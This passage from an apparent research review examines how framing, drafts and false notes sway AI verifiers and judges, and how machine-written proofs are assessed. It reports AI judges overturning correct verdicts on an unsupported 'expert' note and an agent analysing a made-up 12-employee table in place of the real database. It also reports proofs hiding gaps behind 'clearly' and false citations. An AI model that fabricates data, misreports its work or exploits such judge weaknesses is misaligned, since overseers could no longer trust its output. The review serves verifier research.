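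Zhu and colleagues tried the reverse, changing solutions to make them easier to judge. Adding outside information helped raters detect errors, but rephrasing the solutions or making their wording reflect the model's confidence did not. This suggests that the content of a solution matters more than its style, although testing edits meant to help raters may not show how much misleading edits could hurt their accuracy.

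*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. For each of 40 cases, the researchers wrote one false answer and showed it to three AI verifiers twice, once with clearly worded output from a software tool and once with misleadingly worded output. A similar experiment on worked solutions would keep the problem, the error and the final answer fixed and change only the wording of the steps.

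## Experiments that change what an AI verifier reads

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a wrong solution makes a model's own solution worse. Other researchers have instead added a false note from a supposed expert, a stated number of errors or a description of the author. All these experiments keep the task fixed and vary only the text around it, so that text must cause any reliable change in performance. Only the first uses a solver's reasoning, so the others provide only limited evidence about persuasive solutions.

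### Solving a problem after reading a wrong solution

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on eight tasks covering competition mathematics, science, general knowledge, program behavior and a number puzzle. To save money, they ran the three commercial models only on the mathematics. Each model first solved the problems without a draft, then again after reading one or two wrong drafts. In the second setting, the researchers instructed the model to check the draft step by step, give a verdict on it and write a correct solution.

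The drafts were real attempts by the three open models that did best on each task. The researchers kept only problems that these models solved some of the time, because obviously bad drafts on very hard problems would have been a poor test.

On competition mathematics, reading a single wrong draft lowered accuracy by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points for most of the open models. The losses were often larger on the other tasks. The commercial models were more robust, with GPT-5 losing at most about 6 points on any of the four mathematics sets and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so we can't tell whether losses this small would appear on other problems. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so having more to read doesn't explain the drop.

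Repeated attempts can make the problem worse when each one builds on the last. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell when it had to keep improving its own previous answer, but rose when it made the same kind of attempts independently and took the most common answer.

Cheng and colleagues scored the model's new solution, not its verdict on the draft. Accuracy falls when a model accepts a wrong draft and repeats its answer, but also when it correctly rejects the draft and then makes a similar mistake. Only the first is a false acceptance, so we can't convert these losses into catch rates.

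### Comparing answers in the Game of 24

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to see whether the models were following the drafts. The player must combine four whole numbers into 24 with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. The distance between two trees is the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation.

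Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the wrong draft is (8 − 4) × (6 − 2), which makes 16. A model that reads the draft might answer (8 − 4) × (6 + 2), which is also wrong because it makes 32. This answer differs from the draft by one change, from a minus sign to a plus. A model that starts afresh might find (8 × 6) ÷ (4 − 2), which correctly makes 24. Its tree has the same shape as the draft's, but two operations and two numbers are different, so the distance is 4.

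Across the models tested, answers written after reading a wrong draft were more similar to that draft than answers to the same puzzle written without it. The instructions allowed models to reuse sound ideas, which might have explained the resemblance, but the resemblance remained when the researchers removed that permission. A correct answer can also resemble a wrong draft, so the resemblance doesn't show that an answer is wrong. It is still good evidence that a draft influences how a model approaches a problem, which is part of what inherited framing means.

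### Drafts labeled as wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models went wrong only because they believed the draft. In this version of the experiment, they repeatedly told the models in the instructions that the draft's final answer was incorrect. If belief in the draft were the only cause, this should have prevented the errors. The table shows accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and on the Game of 24.

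| Model | Competition: no draft | Wrong draft | Draft labeled wrong | Game of 24: no draft | Wrong draft | Draft labeled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 77.3% | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% | 79.5% | 56.7% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% | 78.5% | 43.4% | 60.5% |

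The label raised accuracy in seven of these eight comparisons, sometimes by a lot, but never fully restored it. In the eighth, GPT-OSS-120B did worse on the competition problems with the label than without it. GPT-OSS-20B regained 33 of the 37 points it had lost on the Game of 24, so trusting the draft probably caused much of that loss. On one set of general-knowledge questions, most models did better with a labeled draft than with no draft. Those questions are multiple-choice, so learning that one option is wrong makes the right one easier to find.

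The researchers also looked separately at the runs in which a model had itself judged the draft incorrect. On the competition problems, Nemotron-32B solved 86% in these runs, compared with 80% without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B solved only 34%, compared with 57%. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse even though this selection favors the runs with a draft, since a model that spots the error is more likely to have understood the problem. A verifier that judges a solution correctly may therefore still be influenced by it in its own working.

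Cleaning up the draft first helped, but not consistently. In one method, the model revised the draft before solving the problem. In another, it partly solved the problem before reading the draft, by writing a general plan, and then kept only the parts of the draft that fit the plan. On difficult science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 58% with no draft and 23% with a wrong one. Revising the wrong draft raised the score to 27%, and filtering it against the plan raised it to 58%. But on a task about predicting program inputs, the same model scored 76% with no draft and 63% after filtering.

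Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. On one competition, its accuracy after reading a wrong draft rose from 18% to 41%, still below the 52% it had reached without a draft before this training. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts. This matters less for a verifier, which judges the draft rather than building on it.

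### A false note for judges that can test the work

A verifier that can run programs and inspect files should depend less on what others tell it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI judges that evaluated the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The judges could read the full record of an agent's actions and investigate for themselves, for example by querying a database or running a program. The tasks included reorganizing files, repairing software and searching the web. Automatic tests or other fixed checks established whether each agent had succeeded.

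Each judge assessed about 980 attempts three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict on each. They then repeated the process with a short note that contradicted the judge's verdict. The note was supposedly from an expert who had already reviewed the work, and it contained no evidence.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
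| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

Opus, the most accurate judge, was also the easiest to sway. If the false note had appeared only where Opus was right, its accuracy would have fallen from 76% to 47%. The share of correct verdicts overturned also varied by task, from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, although the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts. Some verdicts would have changed by chance, but using the majority of three makes this less common.

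As the last column shows, all four judges were more likely to change a wrong verdict than a correct one. This suggests that the evidence they gathered still affected their verdicts and that they did not simply obey the note.

A note from someone who claimed no expertise and admitted to only a quick look still overturned about 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note.

### Three ways the judges failed

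Brown and colleagues compared each judge's work with and without the note and sorted the harmful reversals into three kinds.

The first is over-trust, in which the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, both with and without the note. When it had the note, it acknowledged this evidence but still failed the agent, citing the expert's opinion.

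A judge can also make up a reason to agree. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files into the right folders, then failed the agent for working in the wrong directory, even though the judge's own check had shown that the directory was correct.

In the remaining cases, the judge stops investigating too early. One agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 employees and analyzed that instead. Without a note, the judge used its tools 30 times, found the real data and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When a note praised the work, the judge stopped after 11 uses and gave it 95. It had noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, but treated this as a minor concern.

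Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful reversals by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. The two open models' failures were spread more evenly across the categories. A panel of AI models classified the reversals, so three people independently labeled 97 of them to check its work. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invention. The panel agreed with them on about three-quarters of the cases and overused the "invention" label, so the main finding still holds.

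It is less certain that the judges "knew" the right verdict and then abandoned it. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's written reasoning may justify a conclusion the model has already reached. A correct statement partway through the reasoning shows that the judge had the evidence it needed, but it doesn't show how the judge reached its verdict.

The note changed the Claude judges' verdicts more often when they investigated longer, while the open models showed the opposite pattern. This doesn't show that the extra work caused the reversals, since a judge that finds evidence against the note may take more steps trying to reconcile the two.

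### Which notes had the most effect

Notes that condemned good work, which lead to false rejections, usually did more damage than notes that praised bad work, which lead to false acceptances.

| Task | Correct approvals overturned | Correct rejections overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

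The overall figure of up to about 40% therefore combines two problems. A reassuring note had the weaker effect on most tasks, but it still overturned more than a third of correct rejections on software repairs, where the agents' own passing tests may have made the reassurance more plausible.

In a separate experiment with Sonnet, the researchers varied the note and counted how many types of error the judge reported in failed attempts. Stating that errors were present had a much larger effect than asking the judge to check for them. Confident notes worked better than tentative ones, and notes from an expert worked better than notes from another AI judge.

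The note had the most effect when it was placed in the judge's main instructions, and roughly half as much when it appeared inside the record of the agent's work. A solver's reassurances would normally appear in that record, so the results for the expert's note probably overstate what a solver could achieve with a bare claim of success. But a solver can also offer detailed reasons, which these notes did not. The experiment therefore shows that judges defer to outside opinions, but it does not measure how often a persuasive solution misleads them.

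Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. Without any remedy, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones in this test.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning not to rely on earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past work | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each point | 16% | 19% |
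| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The simple warning worked best, although the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. It also removed most of the useful corrections. That loss is smaller than it looks, because the researchers attributed only about a third of the corrections across all four judges to better investigation. In many of the others, the judge had deferred to a note that happened to be right. If there is no reason to show the judge an earlier verdict, leaving it out is simpler than adding a warning.

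### Telling a checker how many errors to expect

A note can influence a checker without giving a verdict. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages from learners' essays. Each passage had three to seven known errors. Some instructions didn't say how many errors there were, some gave the true number, and others gave a number two too high or two too low.

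The high and low numbers given to the models differed by four. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the high number than when given the low one, so they came close to reporting whatever number they had received. The two Gemini models changed their counts by only about 0.2, but they reported too few errors in every condition, so they weren't better checkers.

Telling the models the true number of errors made their counts much more accurate but barely improved their ability to find the errors. In a follow-up with 83 passages, the average score for the count rose by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score for the corrections rose by 0.04.

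In two cases, telling a checker to expect the wrong number of errors made it report false ones or omit a real one it could find. GPT-4o found one genuine error in a passage when given no expected number. When told to expect six, it reported six, mostly by adding nonexistent spacing errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors in another passage, including the misspelling "intesively". When told to expect two, it listed two and left out the misspelling.

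A low number also improved all six models' results on a score that penalizes false alarms more heavily than missed errors, presumably because the models dropped doubtful items along with genuine ones. But for someone checking a solution, the risk is missed errors, and a model told to find "the error" may stop after finding one.

### Descriptions that surround computer code

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, studied whether similar information affects the search for security flaws. Eight models judged whether code in several programming languages was safe or vulnerable. The researchers kept the code the same but varied the author's reputation, the result of an earlier check, and the description of the task or its consequences.

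The description of the task had the largest and most consistent effect. All eight models flagged more of the flawed code when the description was alarming than when it was reassuring, and the average difference was about a third of the usual share flagged. The result of an earlier analysis changed detection by about 24% and the author's reputation by about 18%, but some models moved in the opposite direction from the one expected. GPT 5.2, for example, flagged fewer flaws when told that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable.

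For C and C++, the tests also included 435 harmless pieces of code to compare with 435 flawed ones. Alarming descriptions increased false alarms almost exactly as much as they increased detections, so the models became more likely to call code vulnerable but no better at telling flawed code from harmless code.

In nine cases, GPT 5.2 correctly changed its verdict to "vulnerable" after reading that a respected security engineer had written the code. In its explanations, it identified the actual flaw in only two of these cases and part of it in two more. In the other five, it gave a plausible but wrong reason.

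In every condition, only about half of the C and C++ code that the models flagged was flawed, which is roughly what flagging at random would achieve. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reviewers who can usually tell flawed code from sound code. The descriptions generally affected detection more for flaws that require reasoning about how a program runs than for flaws with a recognizable pattern, so context may matter less when the code itself provides a clear answer.

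Shahriar and colleagues argue that the rise in false alarms shows bias, because a closer look at safe code should not reveal a flaw, but this isn't conclusive. A sensible reviewer who couldn't decide from the code alone would also give weight to an earlier test result, and would then flag more code, both safe and flawed. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that missed flaws have very serious consequences has a good reason to be stricter. The models' explanations are stronger evidence of a problem, because they gave false reasons for the verdicts and didn't disclose the reliance on the earlier result.

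### How far the comparison with people goes

Researchers often describe these effects with terms from psychology, and some of them closely resemble human errors. The chess players kept looking at the squares of a familiar solution, and the models in the Game of 24 also stayed near an idea they were supposed to abandon. The examiners in the Mayfield case reinterpreted unclear marks to fit a suspect's fingerprint. Similarly, in one of Brown and colleagues' cases, the judge found the same footnote with and without the expert's note, but accepted it as a reference only without the note.

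The chess and language model results are similar but may have different causes. Eye tracking showed where the chess players were looking, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared finished answers. They suggest that the way language models process text may make them more likely to reuse patterns from a draft, but they did not test this.

The comparison with human anchoring is weakest for error counts. People anchor even on a number they know to be random, but the models in Yang's experiment were given the number as a fact about the passage. A person who trusted that fact would also look for that many errors, even without anchoring. Yang acknowledges that the design can't separate anchoring from imitation or from following instructions. A closer parallel would give the model a number described as irrelevant.

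Anchoring is very consistent across samples of people, but it varied between AI models. The Gemini models hardly responded to the stated counts, and GPT 5.2 sometimes reacted against an earlier verdict. These responses may depend more on how developers trained each model than on any shortcut that models share with people. Remedies that work for people, such as listing reasons why a suggested answer might be wrong, therefore need separate tests on AI verifiers.

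## Case reports from machine-written mathematical proofs

AI models now write proofs of research-level theorems, and mathematicians have published their verdicts on many of them. These proofs are a good place to look for errors that persuasive writing helped conceal, because the text is fluent and the readers are experts. Later readers can also often settle a disputed step by filling the gap or finding a counterexample, whereas an auditor may never learn whether a colleague's judgment was right.

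These cases can show that competent readers accepted a flawed proof, but not whether they would have caught the flaw in a plainer version, because nobody randomly assigned readers to different versions of a proof.

### OpenAI's withdrawn verdict

On February 5, 2026, 11 mathematicians released ten problems from their own research as a challenge called First Proof. They kept their proofs secret until the night of February 13, so for a week nobody outside the group had an official solution to compare with. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the AI models the organizers tried produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct. The magazine described most outside submissions as "very convincing nonsense". Experts began questioning some of the more credible submissions almost as soon as the official solutions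 came out.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on February 14, and its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that at least five had a high chance of being correct and that the company no longer thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct. Problem 2 asks whether a single function, chosen in advance, can keep a certain integral finite and nonzero across a family of cases.

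OpenAI credited the official commentary and "further community analysis" for the change, but did not describe the flaw or say who found it. The case is therefore weak evidence about persuasion. The flaw may have been hard to see, the first reviewers may not have known the field well enough, or they may have accepted the argument too readily. Later readers also had an advantage because they could compare the attempt with the official solution.

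The way OpenAI chose its attempts could have made a missed error more likely because, as in the training experiments, this kind of selection can favor errors that reviewers miss. For some problems, people picked the best of several attempts, and the company sometimes asked the model to expand or clarify a proof after experts commented on it. OpenAI does not say whether it chose its attempt at problem 2 this way.

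### Early verdicts on Aletheia's proofs

Google DeepMind published much more detail about how its verdicts changed. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of an AI system called Aletheia, A and B, which ran on different models and produced solutions to the same six problems. Shortly before the deadline, the team emailed the organizers nine verdicts on these solutions. Three of the verdicts later turned out to be wrong.

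| Solution | Verdict before the deadline | Later verdict | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 7, version B | Probably incorrect | Correct | The first verdict was a cautious guess |
| Problem 8, version A | Correct | Inadequate | A closer reading found gaps |
| Problem 10, version A | Incorrect | Correct | A miscommunication with one expert |

Only the verdict on problem 8 was a false acceptance. All three experts approved that proof after a quick reading, but on closer examination of the same text, at least one expert found it "sketchy in some important places", with gaps that were arguably errors. This suggests that haste played a part. The proof's fluency might have made a quick reading seem sufficient, but this case isn't enough to tell whether it did.

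Three outside specialists approved Version B's solution to problem 8, but a mathematician at Google had doubts, so the team asked for more opinions. Of the seven experts eventually consulted, five called the solution correct and two called it incomplete. They disagreed about how much detail a proof needs, particularly at a step that smooths a surface along its edges, but none said the argument contained an error. *RMA* (2026), which also had experts judge first-round proofs, counts any split verdict as inconclusive, whereas Feng and colleagues went by the majority. Any estimate of how often experts miss errors will depend on how split verdicts are treated and whether gaps count as errors.

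A Gemini model screened these solutions before the experts saw them. It was instructed to analyze the problem independently and then verify the solution line by line, but its prompt included the solution from the start. It judged version A's proof for problem 7 fixable and rewrote it, but the rewritten proof was still fatally flawed.

That proof relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number calculated from a shape. Under this rule, the number must be even if a symmetry pairs up all the shape's points, much as a finite set has an even number of members if they can be sorted into pairs. The rule requires assumptions about finiteness that the proof did not justify. The organizers mention the same fallacy in their comments on the problem, so it may be a natural mistake that the checking model would have made alone.

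*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested an AI verifier on ten invalid research-level proofs. The verifier rejected eight and accepted two that made false claims look rigorous. But Sun notes that the model was unfamiliar with the mathematics, so either the presentation or this unfamiliarity could explain the misses.

### Blind grading in the second round

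In the second round, First Proof's organizers ran a more formal test of four AI systems on ten new problems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams had built the other three on top of commercial models. One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions.

Thirty expert mathematicians, three for each problem, graded the solutions in June 2026. The organizers hid which system had written each solution and assigned it to two or three referees, who could rate it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error or gap called for only a minor revision if the referees would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the repair. The editors then combined the reports on each solution into one decision. They rated 5 solutions essentially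 flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19.

The referees did not know which system had written each solution, but they knew that all the solutions came from AI. They probably read more suspiciously than a journal referee who expects a competent human author.

Most of the referees' disagreements were about how serious a fault was. They debated whether to reject one solution to problem 8 or ask for major revisions. The solution stated that a key fact was in the literature, but it wasn't. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. One referee rated a solution to problem 10 between major revisions and rejection. On problem 1, one referee called a solution essentially flawless, while another wanted clearer wording.

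The editors' summaries describe no case where one referee passed a proof that another showed to be wrong. This is reassuring, but the referees met in person and could ask each other for mathematical clarification, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

The organizers also report no errors found after the grading, but they published their results only two days after it ended. A flawed proof would appear in the results as correct if every referee missed its errors. Nobody planted errors in the solutions, so we can't calculate the referees' catch rate or tell whether any of the 17 passing solutions is wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the 39 solutions into a test for other verifiers, with a list of the known errors in each. The test can show how many of those errors a verifier catches, but not whether the list is complete.

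### Gaps at the hardest step

The referees often found that a solution proved the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step. One solution to problem 8 was generally lucid and spent a long time on easy material, but for the crucial step it gave only a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim. A reader who judged the solution by most of its pages would have thought it much more careful than it was.

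ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 5 had a less visible gap. The problem asks whether a certain randomly disturbed system can have more than one stable long-run pattern. The solution correctly identified the key point in ruling this out and cited a theorem to establish it. But the theorem guarantees the necessary property only almost everywhere, not everywhere, as the solution claimed. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. All three referees recommended rejection.

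A citation encourages the reader to treat a step as settled, so the reader is likely to inherit the proof's framing here. But the error would be hard to catch in any style of writing, because the reader has to know exactly what the theorem covers.

Some false citations were easier to catch. One solution to problem 4 quoted a theorem nearly identical to the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such result, and all three referees noticed. Two solutions to problem 3 depended on claims that did not seem to be in the sources they cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of those claims.

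Referees also have to interpret what a solution leaves unclear. One solution to problem 7 repeatedly used the word "admissible" without defining it. The referees took it to mean the condition in the problem statement and judged the proof correct on that reading. They were probably right, but people read in the same charitable way when they answer the question about Moses and the Ark. One referee described an essentially flawless proof for problem 6 as "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Referees could miss an error in a proof like that simply because it is tiring to read.

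### What QED's developers observed

The developers of the proof-writing system *QED* saw similar gaps when they tried leading AI models on research problems. They describe seven kinds of failure, including invented citations, abandoned plans and checkers that try to look for everything at once. Three of the seven directly concern how a solution affects its checker.

When the model wrote and checked a proof in the same session, it tended to accept its own argument. The developers then had the same model check proofs in a separate session, without seeing the earlier reasoning, but it still often missed subtle flaws. Shared blind spots or a preference for familiar reasoning could explain these misses. The developers give no counts for either setup, so we can't tell how much the separation helped.

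The models also used phrases such as "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify" in place of the hardest part of a proof. In the developers' tests, GPT-5.5 Pro tried two probability problems five times each and left out essential steps every time. QED normally has to mark the hardest steps and prove them in full. Without that rule, it worked out the easier half of an estimate and only sketched the harder half.

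In other cases, a model proved a different statement from the one it was given. It might add an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove only a special case. For example, it might prove a claim about all triangles only for right triangles. Every line could be valid, so a verifier who checked only the lines would accept the proof. As in the solar-installation example, the verifier has to check the proof against the original problem. In the second round of First Proof, one solution to problem 4 proved a weaker theorem than the organizers had asked for.

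QED's finished verifier did much better than these early attempts. It accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 decisions. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked these proofs in separate sessions, so a model can evidently check its own work usefully under the right conditions.

The limit of about 16% given earlier for the error rate among accepted proofs comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a share p of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the proofs are independent, the chance that 17 accepted proofs are all correct is

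(1 − p)^17.

This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.162.

This 95% confidence limit may be too optimistic, because QED fully solved only five of its 18 projects and several of the 17 proofs may concern the same project. The calculation also assumes that the experts made no mistakes.

The paper calls the result a false-positive rate of zero, but the 16% limit is on the share of accepted proofs that are wrong, not the share of wrong proofs that the verifier would accept. Estimating the second share requires knowing how many of the 197 rejected candidates were wrong. The paper reports no expert review of them, so we can't estimate that share or tell how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

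### A false alarm about a reversed condition

Critics of a proof can make mistakes too. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published a collection of ten results produced by an internal model. Two days later, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, reported a reversed condition in the proof of a lemma (a minor result used to prove a larger one), though they agreed that the lemma itself was correct. They later withdrew the objection because the mistake was in their copy of the text.

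The lemma concerns a game that two players play n times, with probability θ of winning all n rounds. According to the lemma, for any δ between 0 and 1, there is a small set of rounds such that, if the players win all of them, their average chance of winning each remaining round is at least 1 − δ. The set contains at most log(1/θ)/δ rounds, provided that this number is less than n.

The proof builds the set one round at a time:

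1. If the average chance of losing a remaining round is above δ, at least one of those rounds has a losing chance above δ. Add that round to the set.
2. Each addition multiplies the chance of winning every round in the set by less than 1 − δ. This chance can never fall below θ, so the additions must eventually stop.
3. When they stop, the average chance of losing a remaining round is at most δ, so the average chance of winning is at least 1 − δ.

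In the version that Sienicki and Sienicki read, the first step continued whenever the average chance of *winning* was above δ. They showed with a small example that this cannot work. Suppose the players have a 95% chance of winning both of two rounds and otherwise lose both, and δ is 0.1. The average chance of winning is 0.95, which is above δ, so the procedure continues and looks for a round with a losing chance above 0.1, but each round's losing chance is only 0.05. The procedure should already have stopped, since 0.95 is above the target of 0.9.

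This criticism was valid for the formula they read. But OpenAI's proof had a bar over the symbol for winning, which made it the symbol for losing, and software dropped the bar when extracting the text from the PDF. Sienicki and Sienicki had suggested that a sign for the opposite event was missing, but they thought the proof itself omitted it.

The case is therefore a false rejection of a correct step. The original note presented it as an example of a plausible AI-written argument hiding a small but decisive error, so anyone collecting such examples in early August would have counted it as evidence that fluent proofs mislead their readers.

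Sienicki and Sienicki later collected 18 assessments covering all ten results and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result that was still standing. They caution that the assessments varied in depth and did not come from 18 independent reviewers, and that they organized the project themselves. They also recommend that reviewers keep a withdrawn objection on record, with the reason for withdrawing it, instead of quietly replacing it.

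## Trials of protocols that control what the checker sees

If a solution's reasoning can mislead a verifier, one remedy is to withhold that reasoning until the verifier has done some work alone. Researchers have tried this with people and with AI models. They have also tried milder measures, such as showing only the final answer, adding a correct solution for comparison, or hiding the solver's rough notes. Few of these trials report both a catch rate and a false-rejection rate, so we often have to infer the drawbacks from other figures.

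### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Online workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by showing how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

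Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing" and pooled them in the main analysis of 199 people. The table shows how well participants chose which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
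| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing raised the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected from 36% to 52%. This is the closest figure to a catch rate, although about half of those who rejected a wrong suggestion then chose another wrong ingredient. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also made less use of good advice. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% with cognitive forcing.

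On questions the AI got wrong, people using cognitive forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, so we can't tell from the study how much of the benefit came from deciding first. Participants found the forcing designs more complex to use. Those who trusted the AI less tended to do better when it was wrong.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested deciding first, without any other intervention, on experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI tool flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the flags and could revise it. The researchers compared the diagnoses with the majority opinion of 10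 to 13 other radiologists.

| | Flags shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Agreed with a flag that a finding was present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

Deciding first made the radiologists agree with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. In the figures for the clearer findings, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and fell by 2 when it was right. At those rates, deciding first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. With so few radiologists, though, both differences could be due to chance. Someone who cares mostly about catching the AI's errors might still prefer deciding first,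 especially since it took no more time.

The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. The 70 were about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. These radiologists were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer protects people from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice in general. A better protocol might send every disagreement to a third person instead of asking the first person to reconsider.

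The radiologists saw flags and confidence levels, and the online workers saw two numbers in support of each suggestion, so neither group checked a worked solution. A long argument might persuade people to give up their first answer more often, as the AI assistant did in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

### When the checker cannot solve the problem

How much solving first helps depends on how accurate the verifier's own answers are. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 problems right, and a verifier solves each problem without seeing the solver's solution, then flags every solution whose answer differs from its own. The invented figures below compare a strong verifier with a weak one.

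| | Strong verifier | Weak verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the right answer alone | 90% | 30% |
| Repeats the solver's mistake when the solver is wrong | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong solutions flagged | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct solutions flagged | 8 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Flagged solutions that are wrong | 19 of 27 (70%) | 16 of 72 (22%) |

The weak verifier flags 80% of the wrong solutions, but its flags carry almost no information, because a flagged solution is barely more likely to be wrong than any other, and 20% of all solutions are wrong. If the verifier rejects everything it flags, it throws out most of the correct solutions. If it instead sides with the solver whenever they disagree, to allow for its weakness, it catches no errors.

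The best evidence that solving first helps AI models comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, where the judge was strong enough to solve most of the problems itself. It accepted almost no wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first, but accepted most of them when it reworked the problem with the proposed answer in view.

Some developers instead tell verifiers not to solve the problem themselves. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses a typical prompt of this kind as a baseline. It tells the verifier to inspect the solution step by step and allows only trivial local derivations. This saves computation and makes sense if the verifier is too weak to solve the problem. But a verifier that follows this instruction has no answer of its own to compare with the solver's.

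### Checking a bare answer first

Seeing an answer before solving a problem can also help. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, gave models a guess, warned them that it might be wrong, and asked them to check it before solving the problem. The guess required no knowledge of the problem, since it was "1" for every mathematics problem and a random option for multiple-choice science questions.

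Wu and Yao illustrate the idea with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting but wrong answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. A model that first checks the guess that the ball costs $1 has to work out that the bat would then cost $2 and the pair $3. This makes it write down both conditions, so it is more likely to use both when it solves the puzzle and to find the right answer, 5 cents.

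The table shows accuracy without a guess and with one.

| Model | Grade-school math | Competition math | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.0% → 87.2% | 59.8% → 65.6% | 30.8% → 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.9% → 95.8% | 75.6% → 78.8% | 42.4% → 44.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 84.2% → 88.6% | 45.6% → 52.6% | 27.1% → 30.3% |

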